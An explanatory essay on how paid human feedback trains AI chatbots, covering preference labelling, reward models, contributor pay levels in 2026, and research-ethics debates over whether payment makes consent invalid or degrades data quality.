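# Payment, undue inducement and the validity of human feedback used to train AI

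## What people are paid to do when they train AI, and on what terms

Human feedback means the judgments, examples and test results that people supply to train or evaluate an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a model to predict text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. It learns to do so in a later stage called post-training, which relies partly on human feedback. Much of this feedback is paid work, done by people ranging from annotators in Kenya who earn a few dollars an hour to American lawyers who earn several hundred. Many of them need the income.

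Payment raises two worries. The first, from research ethics, is that an offer of money may undermine someone's consent, for instance by leading them to overlook a risk. Ethicists call this undue inducement. The second, about measurement, is that people who answer for money may hurry, guess or give the answer they think the buyer wants, so that the developer trains a model on opinions the respondents don't hold. Discussions of AI data work often treat the two worries as one, though they call for different evidence. Much of the evidence on both comes from clinical trials and surveys, and whether it applies to AI work needs to be checked case by case.

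### Three kinds of contribution

A preference label is a contributor's choice of the best of two or more model answers, or a rating of a single answer. For example, a user might ask for a polite email declining a wedding invitation. The contributor reads two drafts, finds the first stiff and the second warm, and labels the second as better by clicking on it.

A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour for the model to imitate. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, a former marketing writer under the pseudonym Katya describes producing demonstrations. She joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that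 made it ideal. One task took several hours.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find its faults. A contributor might pose as a user who wants to poison a relative and keep rewording the request until the model answers. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes lawsuits in which workers accuse the data company Scale AI of making them talk to a chatbot about how to poison or murder someone. Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers of such topics beforehand and that they can stop a task at any time.

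The same person may do more than one of these jobs within weeks. After the writing project, Mercor offered Katya work rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English. She judged whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone.

### From a click to a trained model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard process for turning preference labels into a finished chatbot, then proposes changes to it. Each record in the dataset contains a prompt, two answers and the contributor's choice between them. For the wedding email, the record contains the user's request, the stiff draft, the warm draft and the contributor's choice of the warm one. Developers pool such records from many contributors, sometimes collecting millions.

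They then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. No contributor ever supplies that number. The developer infers it from the choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the two answers have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

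The last expression is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards, obtained by dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every reward would not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Suppose that early in training the reward model gives the warm email a reward of 0.2 and the stiff one 0.7. Under the formula, the chance that a person picks the warm email is then 38%. The contributor did pick it, so the training procedure makes that choice more probable by raising the warm email's reward and lowering the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, here 62%. A surprising label therefore changes the rewards much more than one that already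 fits them, whether the surprise comes from an unusual taste or a slip of the mouse.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Contributors do not need to look at any of these answers. The choice about the wedding email now has some small effect on how the chatbot declines other things on a user's behalf. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on contributors' choices between the same pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

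All this assumes that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Liu and colleagues, who point out that developers mostly make this assumption without noticing, instead model a contributor who considers an item properly with some probability, η, and otherwise flips a coin. The two kinds of label look the same in the dataset. A checker can't find the coin flips by looking for wrong answers either, because two careful people may prefer different emails.

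### The supply chain

Developers contract out much of this work. A developer orders data from a vendor, and the vendor runs its own platform or hires one. The platform recruits contributors, assigns tasks, monitors the work and pays them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that supply coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta.

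Workers often find it hard to see how the companies above them are connected. The main example in *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the campaigning organisation Privacy International, is Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI owned. Journalists found in 2023 that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know of the connection, and that neither company's website mentioned the other. Some workers did not know what their labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Three years later, Katya, who was paid at a much higher rate, heard her managers refer only to "the client".

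A contributor who does not know who is buying her work, or for what purpose, only partly understands what she has agreed to. The developer receives her label without knowing the circumstances in which she produced it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tries to influence conditions further down the supply chain through its contracts. It states that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and that its procurement contracts contain wellness standards for crowd workers, but the statement gives no minimum pay rate.

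Contributors' contracts tend to be loose. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for people to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials, offers ten to twenty hours a week as an independent contractor, on a project that the company may extend, shorten or end early. Katya had signed a contract and agreed to a background check and monitoring software on her computer, but her project stopped two days after she began, and a few days later a supervisor announced its cancellation.

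### Forms of payment

Under a piece rate, the platform pays for each finished task. AFP, in a report published in Dawn, interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. To make $15 an hour, she would have to finish a task every minute at the higher rate or every twelve seconds at the lower one. The rate can also change. According to Privacy International, former Scale AI employees described a mechanism like surge pricing, in which pay depended on how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data.

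Platforms that pay by the hour often attach a time allowance to each task. In a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, reported in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of the respondents who had such allowances felt that they were often too short for accurate work. A worker who must keep to the allowance is under much the same pressure as one on a piece rate.

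Bonuses are extra pay for measured quality. Liu and colleagues analyse two simple bonus contracts mathematically, without surveying what vendors pay in practice. In a binary contract, the contributor is paid more for passing a quality threshold than for missing it. In a linear contract, pay rises by a fixed amount with each point of the quality score. They compare each contract with an ideal in which the company could observe effort directly. As the number of checked items, n, grows, the linear contract's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the binary contract's shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

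It is hard to check whether contributors are making an effort. On three of the four preference datasets examined in one study, even an ideal checker would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to tell a committed contributor from a slacker with tolerable confidence, because so many of the comparisons are close. For a contributor who produces a thousand labels a week, that means redoing a large share of the work. The study's less laborious proposal is to show the contributor the same item twice and see whether they repeat their choice. This measures consistency, which a person could achieve with a lazy rule such as always picking the longer answer.

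### Levels of pay in 2026

Most public figures on pay are advertised rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a figure for the top of the market. *The AI Training Rate Card* is broader. AITraining.jobs, a job board, reads the platforms' public listings every hour and computes median rates by platform and kind of work. The board's front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gives an overall median. The union survey is better evidence of what people actually take home.

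| Work | Pay in US dollars | What the figure records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 an hour | Advertised rate, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Red-teaming, open to US residents | Median $90 an hour; $50 to $150 by platform | Advertised rates, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Generalists writing questions and answers | $50 to $60 an hour | One advertisement | Mercor |
| AI training jobs of all kinds | Median $50 an hour; typically $35 to $150 | 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms, December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
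| US data workers | Median $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | Answers from 160 workers | Communications Workers of America |
| Kenyan annotators | As little as $2 an hour | Reports from about 2023 and 2024 | Privacy International |
| Labelling from Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | One worker's account, October 2025 | Dawn |

The board's $50 median is not a reliable guide to what a typical contributor earns. Contributors earn an advertised rate only for the hours a project supplies, and Katya's project supplied two days of work. The board also counts listings rather than people, so a listing that attracts one lawyer weighs as much as one that takes on five hundred annotators, and the median excludes piecework without an hourly rate. The site has a commercial interest in the market, because *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), another of its pages, discloses that the site may earn a commission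 when a reader signs up through some of its links.

The union's median of $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year, but it overstates what workers earn for their time if they also wait unpaid for tasks. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week makes less than $12 for each hour at the desk. The sample is small, the union ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Some of the respondents' work, such as rating search results, is also not chatbot training. The $15 and the $50 describe different people doing partly different work, so the gap between them does not measure how much platforms exaggerate.

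Skill and country explain much of the range in pay, but not all of it. AITraining.jobs found that, among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same broad kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, median advertised pay ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. These categories are broad, and the same one may include both surgeons and bookkeepers. Still, a contributor who sees only one platform has little way to know whether its offer is high or low.

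### How much alignment still depends on paid people

Alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers and users intend, once relied heavily on preference labels. Developers now combine these labels with written principles, AI-generated feedback and automatic checks. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published alongside the model, Anthropic describes post-training as aimed at behaviour in line with the values in the constitution it wrote for Claude. In AI-generated feedback, a model judges answers in place of a human contributor. Liu and colleagues note that developers often mix AI-generated data with human labels. Automatic checks can run a model's code and record whether it works, so the model can practise programming by trial and error without a person watching.

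Paid contributors are still part of this mixture. In the same system card, Anthropic lists three jobs for them: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (red-teaming). In a report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, Anthropic names human feedback and the constitution among the methods it uses to train Claude to protect users from harmful content. Some feedback is unpaid. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and bug reports, along with data that users have expressly allowed it to use.

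The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The total is an upper limit on paid contributions through those platforms, because Anthropic's own staff used the same infrastructure and an exchange is not the same as a label.

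Anthropic does not state in these documents how much of Claude's behaviour comes from paid feedback rather than from the constitution or AI-generated judgments, and the balance may differ at other developers. It is safe to conclude only that one leading laboratory still regularly uses paid feedback from tens of thousands of people for alignment, and that this feedback is one influence among several.

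Developers can manage without people when a machine can do the scoring. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological risk and held no expert red-teaming sessions, reasoning that the model did not go beyond an earlier one. Developers pay people to judge work that no program can score. 凤凰网 explains that there is no objective test of good financial analysis or good advertising copy, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work consists of. If this continues, paid judgment will be concentrated in areas where nobody can look up the right answer and bad judgments are hardest to catch.

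### Consent and validity

Whether payment has compromised consent depends on whether the person understood what she was agreeing to, whether she could have refused, and whether the money distorted her view of the risks. Validity, by contrast, is a property of data. It is the degree to which they measure what they are taken to measure, which for preference labels means people's considered preferences. Consent can be compromised without making the data invalid, and vice versa, as four imaginary contributors show.

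| | Valid labels | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound consent** | A lawyer with a steady practice reads the terms, takes on a few hours of grading and gives her honest professional opinion. | A student with enough to live on understands the job perfectly well and clicks at random while watching television. |
| **Compromised consent** | A man behind on his rent lets the fee blind him to the strain of red-teaming, then does the work with great care because he cannot afford to lose the account. | A woman takes a job after the platform has hidden how disturbing it is, and rushes through it to get away from the material. |

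The student's case is easy to underrate because nobody has wronged him. A worker doesn't have to be lazy to end up in the same position. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A person can freely accept such a task, fully understanding its terms, and still produce a label that gives the developer no information. The case of the man behind on his rent is harder for a developer to notice, because his work is excellent and will pass every quality check.

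Changing pay to fix either undue inducement or poor feedback can make the other problem worse. A developer who lowers the fee for red-teaming so that nobody is tempted to ignore the risks may lose the people who would have done the work carefully. A generous bonus for accuracy may improve the labels but make the job harder for someone short of money to turn down.

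## Can an offer of money make consent invalid?

Ana owes her landlord $600, due in two weeks. A data platform offers her work labelling text that describes violence and sexual abuse. A developer will use the labelled text to train a chatbot to avoid such material. The platform describes the texts accurately, warns her that some people find them distressing, and lets her stop at any time. Comparable work where she lives pays about $15 an hour. Suppose the platform offers her $3, $15 or $60 an hour, and she accepts.

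Ana is hypothetical, but research ethicists have argued about cases like hers since the 1970s, usually involving clinical trials rather than labelling. Consent gives a researcher or an employer permission to do things to someone that would otherwise wrong them. If the money made Ana's consent invalid, the platform lacks that permission even if she comes to no harm. Ethicists disagree about what could make her consent invalid when nobody has lied to her or threatened her.

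### Coercion and undue influence in the Belmont Report

In 1979, a US national commission issued the Belmont Report, the founding document of American research ethics. The report holds that valid consent requires information, comprehension and voluntariness, and that voluntariness requires freedom from coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made deliberately to obtain compliance. Undue influence works through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward".

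Nobody has threatened Ana, so none of the three wages involves coercion. Undue influence is much harder to judge, because applying any of the four adjectives in its definition requires already knowing the answer. A reward is excessive if it exceeds what is proper, and the commission gave no way to find out what is proper. It conceded that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

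The commission also wrote that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue if the subject is especially vulnerable, and elsewhere listed the economically disadvantaged as a vulnerable group. On that reading, $15 an hour could be acceptable for Ana's neighbour, who has savings, and undue for Ana. Anyone who applied this literally would have to cut her pay or turn her away because she is poor.

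Members of ethics boards, which must approve research on people before it starts, have had to decide for themselves when payment becomes coercive. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) cites a 2012 survey of board members, researchers and others in the field, in which 65% of respondents agreed that payment is coercive if it gets people to take part who otherwise would not. That standard would make most jobs coercive too. The paper also quotes the chair of one board, who thought a gift card for an hour's interview probably wasn't "particularly coercive" but $600 for a blood sample might be "a little coercive".

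### Why most philosophers deny that offers coerce

Most philosophers who have written on the subject think those respondents are mistaken. Wertheimer and Miller (2008), in *Payment for research participation*, argue that an offer of a benefit cannot amount to coercion. On their test, A coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if A proposes to violate B's rights, or to neglect an obligation to B, unless B complies, and B has no reasonable alternative but to accept.

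Millum and Garnett illustrate the test with a robber and a surgeon. The robber demands money and threatens to shoot. The surgeon tells a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die unless he agrees to an operation, and may charge him for it. The victim and the patient both face death if they refuse, but only the robber proposes to take away something the other person has a right to.

If Ana turns down the platform's offer, she is no worse off than before, still owing $600 to somebody else. The platform would be coercing her if it owed her $200 for last month's work and refused to pay until she took on the abusive texts. A threat to stop sending her any work is a harder case, because it coerces her only if she has a moral claim to further work, and contracts in this business tend not to promise any. On this test, a platform that owes its workers less has fewer ways to coerce them,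 unless long service creates obligations that the contract leaves out.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp had reached a similar position in their 1986 book *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. For them, coercion requires a credible threat of harm so severe that the person cannot resist acting to avoid it. Coercion matters because it lets one person control what another does, and a controlled choice is not autonomous. An offer usually leaves the recipient in control, since she can accept because she wants the money. But on this reasoning, an offer could control someone without coercing her if she wants to refuse it and can't. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for limiting payments on that possibility.

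Wertheimer and Miller also allow that payment may sometimes be an undue inducement. Largent and Wertheimer, in *Concerns Over Coercion and Undue Influence are Slowing the Pace*, explain how this differs from coercion. The robber's victim may reason well but acts involuntarily, whereas a person under undue influence acts voluntarily on reasoning that the offer has distorted. On this view, Ana's consent at $60 an hour is sound as long as she still sees the risk of nightmares accurately, however badly she needs the money.

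Some social scientists find this focus on the two parties too narrow. *The 'empty choice'*, a study of medical research in poor parts of sub-Saharan Africa, discusses "structural coercion", in which poverty and lack of health care push people into research without anyone threatening them. These people may understand their situation well and choose sensibly within it. The idea helps explain why Ana is considering the job at all, but it does not give the platform a reason to prefer one of the three wages, nor does it make her agreement void.

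### Subjection to someone else's purposes

Millum and Garnett accept Wertheimer and Miller's test for when coercion invalidates consent. But they think the worried board members had noticed a real harm, which they call coercion as subjection. In their example, a starving man accepts dangerous and degrading work in exchange for food. The employer hasn't violated any of his rights, and the man is better off than if he had starved. He has still had to set aside his own purposes to serve someone else's, which they consider bad for him in itself.

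Under their definition, a person is subjected to someone else when three conditions hold. First, she acts because it is her only way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad. Second, the other person got her to act by helping to make this her only way. Third, the other person is not moved solely by considerations that also move her. A storm that makes a sailor cancel a trip does not subject him to anyone, because a storm has no will. A charitable gift to a desperate person does not subject her to the giver if both of them simply want her to be better off.

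Millum and Garnett apply the conditions to a drug trial that pays $100 in a place where most people live on less than a dollar a day, and conclude that the trial probably subjects its participants. They reach the opposite conclusion about an American influenza study that pays $5,000, mostly to college students, because a student who turns down the offer may have to borrow more or take a dull job, which is unwelcome but bearable.

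Ana's case seems to fit. She considers eviction unacceptable, she has no other way to raise the money, and the platform wants labels while she wants money for rent. A contributor who took the job because she wanted chatbots to stop producing such text would be less subject to the platform's will, since she would share its aim. Contributors can't easily share an aim they don't know about, and some workers on Remotasks weren't told the aim of their work.

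Millum and Garnett argue that subjection depends on how bad the alternative is, so a large payment is no more coercive than a small one. This seems nearly right in Ana's case. At $3 an hour she would need 200 hours to clear her debt, which is hardly possible in two weeks. The job is then not a way to keep her flat, so it does not subject her unless she needs the money for food. At $15 an hour she needs 40 hours, and all three conditions hold. Their claim therefore holds only above a threshold, which they partly acknowledge in a note about payments too small to relieve anyone's poverty. If anything, $60 an hour is better for her, because she no longer needs the platform after ten hours.

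In *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch object to the second condition. They argue that researchers who did not remove anyone's other options have not helped to make the study the only way out. Millum and Garnett apply the condition differently. On their reading, researchers help simply by making the offer, because before it there was no way out at all. This reading is consistent but has odd results. It implies that the platform contributes to Ana's unfreedom by giving her an option she didn't have. And if a rival platform makes her the same offer the next morning, neither job is her only way of keeping the flat, so strictly speaking neither platform subjects her, although she will spend the same 40 hours reading the same texts. Ana's trouble seems to lie more in her lack of money than in her relation to either platform.

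Even if the account is right, Ana's consent remains valid. Subjection is a harm that benefits can outweigh. Millum and Garnett give the example of uninsured people with HIV who join a study only because it supplies treatment they can't get elsewhere. The study is plainly a good thing, even though they have no real choice. For less clear cases, Millum and Garnett suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or share the study's goals, or paying more to make up for the subjection. A worry about coercive payment can therefore lead to a recommendation to raise the payment. Recruiting people with better alternatives instead of Ana would leave her without the rent money.

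### Emanuel's argument from review

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has called undue inducement "nonsense on stilts". His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An inducement is undue only if it is so attractive that it undermines a person's judgment and leads her to take a serious, unreasonable risk.
2. An ethics board approves a study only if the risks are reasonable for the people the researchers mean to recruit, and it must decide this without counting payment as a benefit.
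3. Money does not change the risks, so it cannot turn a reasonable choice into an unreasonable one.
4. Therefore no payment, however large, is an undue inducement to join a properly approved study.

In Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, Stuart Rennie points out that the unreasonable risk is the only ethical problem in the first premise, however tempting the offer is. He concludes that researchers running a low-risk study could ethically hand out "whopping big sums of cash".

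Premise 3 is more plausible than it may look. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) gives the example of a neighbour, Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If it is reasonable for her to shovel someone's snow for free, it is still reasonable when they offer her $1,000. If she has a heart condition that makes shovelling deadly, a large offer may tempt her to shovel when it is unreasonable to do so, but the danger comes from the shovelling rather than the payment.

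Premise 2 is less secure. Largent and Fernandez Lynch, who agree with much of the argument, note that a board assesses a study for a whole population and cannot know each person in it. A small risk of numb fingers may be reasonable for most people but ruinous for a concert pianist. A Jehovah's Witness might join a study involving a blood transfusion only for the money. Other people lie to get in, as when someone hides a past cancer from a trial that excludes such patients for their own safety. Ana could be an exception if she has survived an assault like those in the texts. A reviewer could rightly judge the work reasonable for most people and be wrong about her. Even so, she might decide with a clear head that keeping her home is worth it, much as people knowingly accept danger when they join the fire service.

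The argument has a larger gap when applied to AI, because a commercial labelling project may never go before an ethics board. Largent and colleagues, including Emanuel, regard independent review as an advantage that research has over other paid work, and their defence of payment depends on it. They write that if the oversight system can't be trusted to approve only reasonable studies, offering participation at all is a problem and questions of payment are moot. In Ana's case, somebody should first make sure the work is acceptably safe, for instance by limiting the hours she spends on the worst material. Reducing her pay from $60 to $15 would not make her safer, since the texts would be the same.

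The $60 might still cloud her judgment. The bioethicist Christine Grady has warned that large sums can "distort judgment and push people toward deception". *Compensation for cures*, which argues for paying volunteers well in risky infection studies, quotes the warning and calls it reasonable, but adds that experts on a board are unlikely to be better than the volunteers at recognizing when money has distorted the volunteers' judgment. Experiments can test whether large payments make people overlook risks.

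### The case against paying too little

In January 2016 a drug trial in Rennes put six men in hospital, one of them brain-dead. News reports dwelt on the €1,900 that each participant was to receive, as if it were a sign of impropriety. Largent and Fernandez Lynch open a 2017 article with this episode and ask what was wrong with the payment, given what people knew when it was offered. A smaller fee would not have made the drug safer. They blame the suspicion on "research exceptionalism", the idea that taking risks in research differs fundamentally from taking risks elsewhere.

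They think that boards worry so much about paying too much that they overlook the harm of paying too little. Low pay may leave a trial short of participants, so that those who do enrol take risks for a study too small to produce an answer. It can also amount to exploitation, meaning taking unfair advantage of someone. In another version of the snow example, a fair price for clearing the drive is $50, but Cate's neighbour offers her $10, take it or leave it. She knows this is unfair but accepts because $10 is better than nothing. Her neighbour exploits her even though she consents and benefits.

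Ana, at $3 an hour, is in the same position. Her consent may be valid, but a platform that points to it hasn't answered the complaint that her pay is unfair. Largent and Fernandez Lynch would not necessarily forbid the offer, since that might leave her with nothing, but they want boards to press for better ones. They suggest paying at least what people in the area would normally receive for similar time and burdens outside research. This applies even to someone who has no such alternative, because otherwise the poorest would get the least. By this standard Ana should get about $15 an hour, even if she would accept $3.

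A local benchmark is hard to apply to work that crosses borders. A $3 wage that is unfair where Ana lives might count as fair in a country with lower wages, although the developer receives the same labels. But exploitation, as Largent and Fernandez Lynch define it, also depends on how benefits and burdens compare between the parties, so $3 could be unfair there too. They describe their benchmark as preliminary.

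Their overall argument is that when a board keeps pay low, it protects a few unusual or deceptive people from undue influence but underpays everyone else. They would rather pay everyone fairly and accept that a few may be unduly influenced. They both signed *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), an open letter complaining that there is still little guidance on which influences are undue.

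### An offer that an unwilling person can't refuse

Al and colleagues think the debate has focused on the wrong kind of undue inducement. They distinguish three kinds: money may distort someone's perception of risk, lead an ineligible person to deceive the researchers, or be irresistible to someone who does not want to take part.

They are worried about irresistible offers. They dismiss distorted risk perception as a reason to limit payments, because experiments suggest that large payments do not stop people from noticing risks and may even make them more cautious. They agree that deception happens, but it is unclear whether smaller payments would reduce it, and researchers have other ways to guard against it, such as using medical tests instead of self-reports and keeping registers of who is already in a trial.

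Suppose instead that Ana once moderated posts for a social network, slept badly for a year and promised herself never to do such work again. Her sister will lend her the rent. Ana easily refuses the work at $3 or $15 an hour, but at $60 she accepts, appalled at herself. Suppose also that she understands what the work involves and that the risk is reasonable. Emanuel would see no undue inducement here, and Wertheimer and Miller would see no coercion. Al and colleagues would say that the money has controlled her and that this is wrong whether or not the work harms her.

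They don't object to all reluctant consent, since plenty of people work voluntarily even though they would rather be doing something else. To separate ordinary reluctance from control, they borrow the philosopher John Christman's idea that a decision is not authentically someone's own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. They propose testing for this indirectly, by checking whether more participants regret joining or drop out when studies offer larger incentives.

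Dropping out is a poor indicator for people who need the money. Ana may hate the work but never miss an hour of it. Regret is more informative, if she can admit it without fearing for her account. An outsider could also say either that she couldn't resist the money or that she decided, on balance, that $60 an hour was worth breaking a promise to herself. Largent and Fernandez Lynch note that it is often impossible to tell which happened. Christman's idea helps define the difference, but Ana may learn which description fits only after she has done the work.

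Al and colleagues conclude that small incentives are acceptable and large ones are not. They suggest a limit of 100 euros until there is better evidence, but they do not derive this figure from data. They note that a small incentive may be enough, since as little as £5 can improve recruitment to a trial. In a study across five trials, promising £100 in the invitation letter raised the number of patients consenting by 5%.

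### Compensation or incentive?

The 100-euro limit applies only to incentives, and Ana's wage may not include any. Al and colleagues classify payments by their justification. Reimbursement covers expenses such as bus fares, and compensation makes up for time and inconvenience. An incentive is money that researchers add solely to persuade people to take part. Al and colleagues use this distinction to answer the objection that a cap would exploit people. Participants are owed fair compensation but not incentives, so a researcher who withholds an incentive takes no unfair advantage of them.

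Most pay for AI data work is compensation in this sense, because platforms pay for hours or finished tasks. If Ana earns $15 an hour, the cap does not apply to her wage. If she earns $3 an hour, Al and colleagues could agree with Largent and Fernandez Lynch that the platform exploits her. If she earns $60 an hour, someone might count $15 as compensation and the other $45 as an incentive, and she would then pass the 100-euro cap in about three hours. The platform could reply that the $45 compensates her for the strain of reading about abuse, and the payment itself would not show which view is right.

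According to Al and colleagues, the philosopher Joanna Różyńska raises a related objection, that the classification's first two categories depend on how a payment affects the recipient's finances, while the third depends on what the payer intends. Al and colleagues admit that the categories can be hard to tell apart but think the distinctions are worth keeping, because different justifications invite different objections. In AI work, the distinction is clearest for a payment such as a $200 bonus for joining a project, which a contributor receives however little she then does. A bonus for accurate labels is harder to classify, since it both rewards the quality of the work and makes the job more attractive.

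A more serious problem is that even fair pay may be too hard to refuse. An offer is hard to resist because of its amount, so Ana will find $60 equally hard to turn down whether the platform calls it an incentive or hazard pay. A poorer worker may be unable to turn down $15, which is no more than fair. Al and colleagues can't recommend paying that worker less, because the worker has a claim to the $15. So if an irresistible offer makes consent involuntary, fair compensation can do so too, and their cap doesn't prevent it.

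Al and colleagues might answer that the standard of voluntariness is lower for jobs. In reply to critics who compare trials to risky work, they say that most jobs require some skill, whereas trial participants let others use their bodies to test something. They therefore hold trials to stricter standards, to protect bodily integrity and public trust in medicine, while accepting that some people may go to the office reluctantly. Labelling takes skill and involves no test on the contributor's body. By this reasoning, Ana's job is closer to office work than to a trial, and the argument for a cap is much weaker. One could try to extend the argument from bodily to mental integrity, since disturbing text may affect Ana's mind as a drug affects the body. That would be a new argument, and it would cover only unpleasant AI data work, not tasks such as comparing emails.

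### When better pay helps and harms

An offer can also be an unjust inducement, one that draws mainly poorer people into bearing a burden from which others benefit. The Belmont Report describes this pattern in the 19th and early 20th centuries, when poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects while improved care went mostly to private patients. The arrangement would have been unfair even if every ward patient had consented.

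Researchers disagree about whether higher pay would make the burden of research fall more or less heavily on poor people. Largent and Fernandez Lynch expect it to attract wealthier people and so spread the burden. Al and colleagues fear that it will first attract even more poor people, because healthy volunteers in drug trials, who often take part for the money, already come mainly from disadvantaged groups. Among patients, however, they find no sign in the trials they review that larger payments appeal especially to the poor. Both groups call for more research.

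Even if the more hopeful prediction is right about labelling, higher pay could leave some of the workers who most need the money without a job. At $3 an hour, most applicants will be people without better options. At $60, law students will apply too, and the platform may prefer them. The burden of making chatbots safe for everyone would then be spread more evenly, but Ana would lose the work and could no longer keep her flat.

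The accounts also lead to different advice about her pay.

| Account | Ana's consent | Her pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer and Miller | No coercion at any wage; unsound only if the money distorts her judgment | No limit follows from coercion |
| Emanuel | No undue inducement at any wage, if independent review finds the risks reasonable | No upper limit |
| Largent and Fernandez Lynch | Usually sound, though $3 exploits her | Raise it to at least $15 |
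| Millum and Garnett | Valid, but $15 and $60 subject her to the platform's will | Pay more to make up for it |
| Al and colleagues | Doubtful at $60 if she is strongly unwilling | Pay fair compensation and cap anything added to persuade her |

Only the last of these gives a reason to hold her pay down, and only above $15. Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe an inverse relationship between undue influence and exploitation, so a board that reduces one risks increasing the other. This fits the range between $15 and $60, but it fits very low wages less well, because an offer can be too small to be fair and still too tempting to refuse. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, on research in Kenya, describes how researchers can keep payments down by working in places where people have few other sources of cash. Someone who needs money for tonight's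 meal can't easily refuse $3 an hour. Raising her wage to $15 removes an unfairness and takes away little of her freedom to refuse, since she had hardly any to begin with. For the worst-paid data workers, then, the fear of undue inducement is a weak reason not to raise wages.

Higher up the scale the conflict is real, but a platform can change more than the wage. Grant and Sugarman, in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research* (2004), consider incentives mostly innocuous but troubling in certain circumstances, such as when a participant depends on the researcher. If the platform is Ana's only source of income, she may keep reading after she wants to stop, for fear of losing later work. American guidance that Millum and Garnett quote gives a similar warning about studies that pay nothing until the participant has finished. A platform could pay Ana $60 for every hour she completes, let her switch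 to harmless texts at a wage that still covers her rent, and promise not to hold switching against her. This would make it easier for her to refuse the disturbing work, and she would keep her full pay for the hours she had already done.

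## Research participants or workers: which rules apply

A platform could offer Ana those terms voluntarily, but whether anyone can force it to do so depends partly on how the law classifies her. If she is a research participant, an ethics board may have to approve the task before she sees it. If she is a worker, her protection comes from labour law, which usually protects independent contractors much less than employees. She may not fit clearly into either category, and many contributors probably don't.

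### The American test for a human subject

The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research with people, binds only institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) explains what the rule implies for people who label data through online platforms.

The Rule applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if an investigator interacts with them, or intervenes in their body or surroundings, and uses or analyses the resulting information. A living person is also a human subject if an investigator obtains or uses private information that identifies them.

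Nearly all labelling for research involves some interaction, and the researchers nearly always use the result, so the classification depends mostly on whether the information is about the contributor. A doctor who measures a patient's blood pressure for a study obtains information about the patient, even if the purpose of the study is to learn about a disease. A contributor who marks the bicycles in a photograph also supplies information, but it is about the photograph. Kaushik and colleagues describe this as information from the contributor but not about her.

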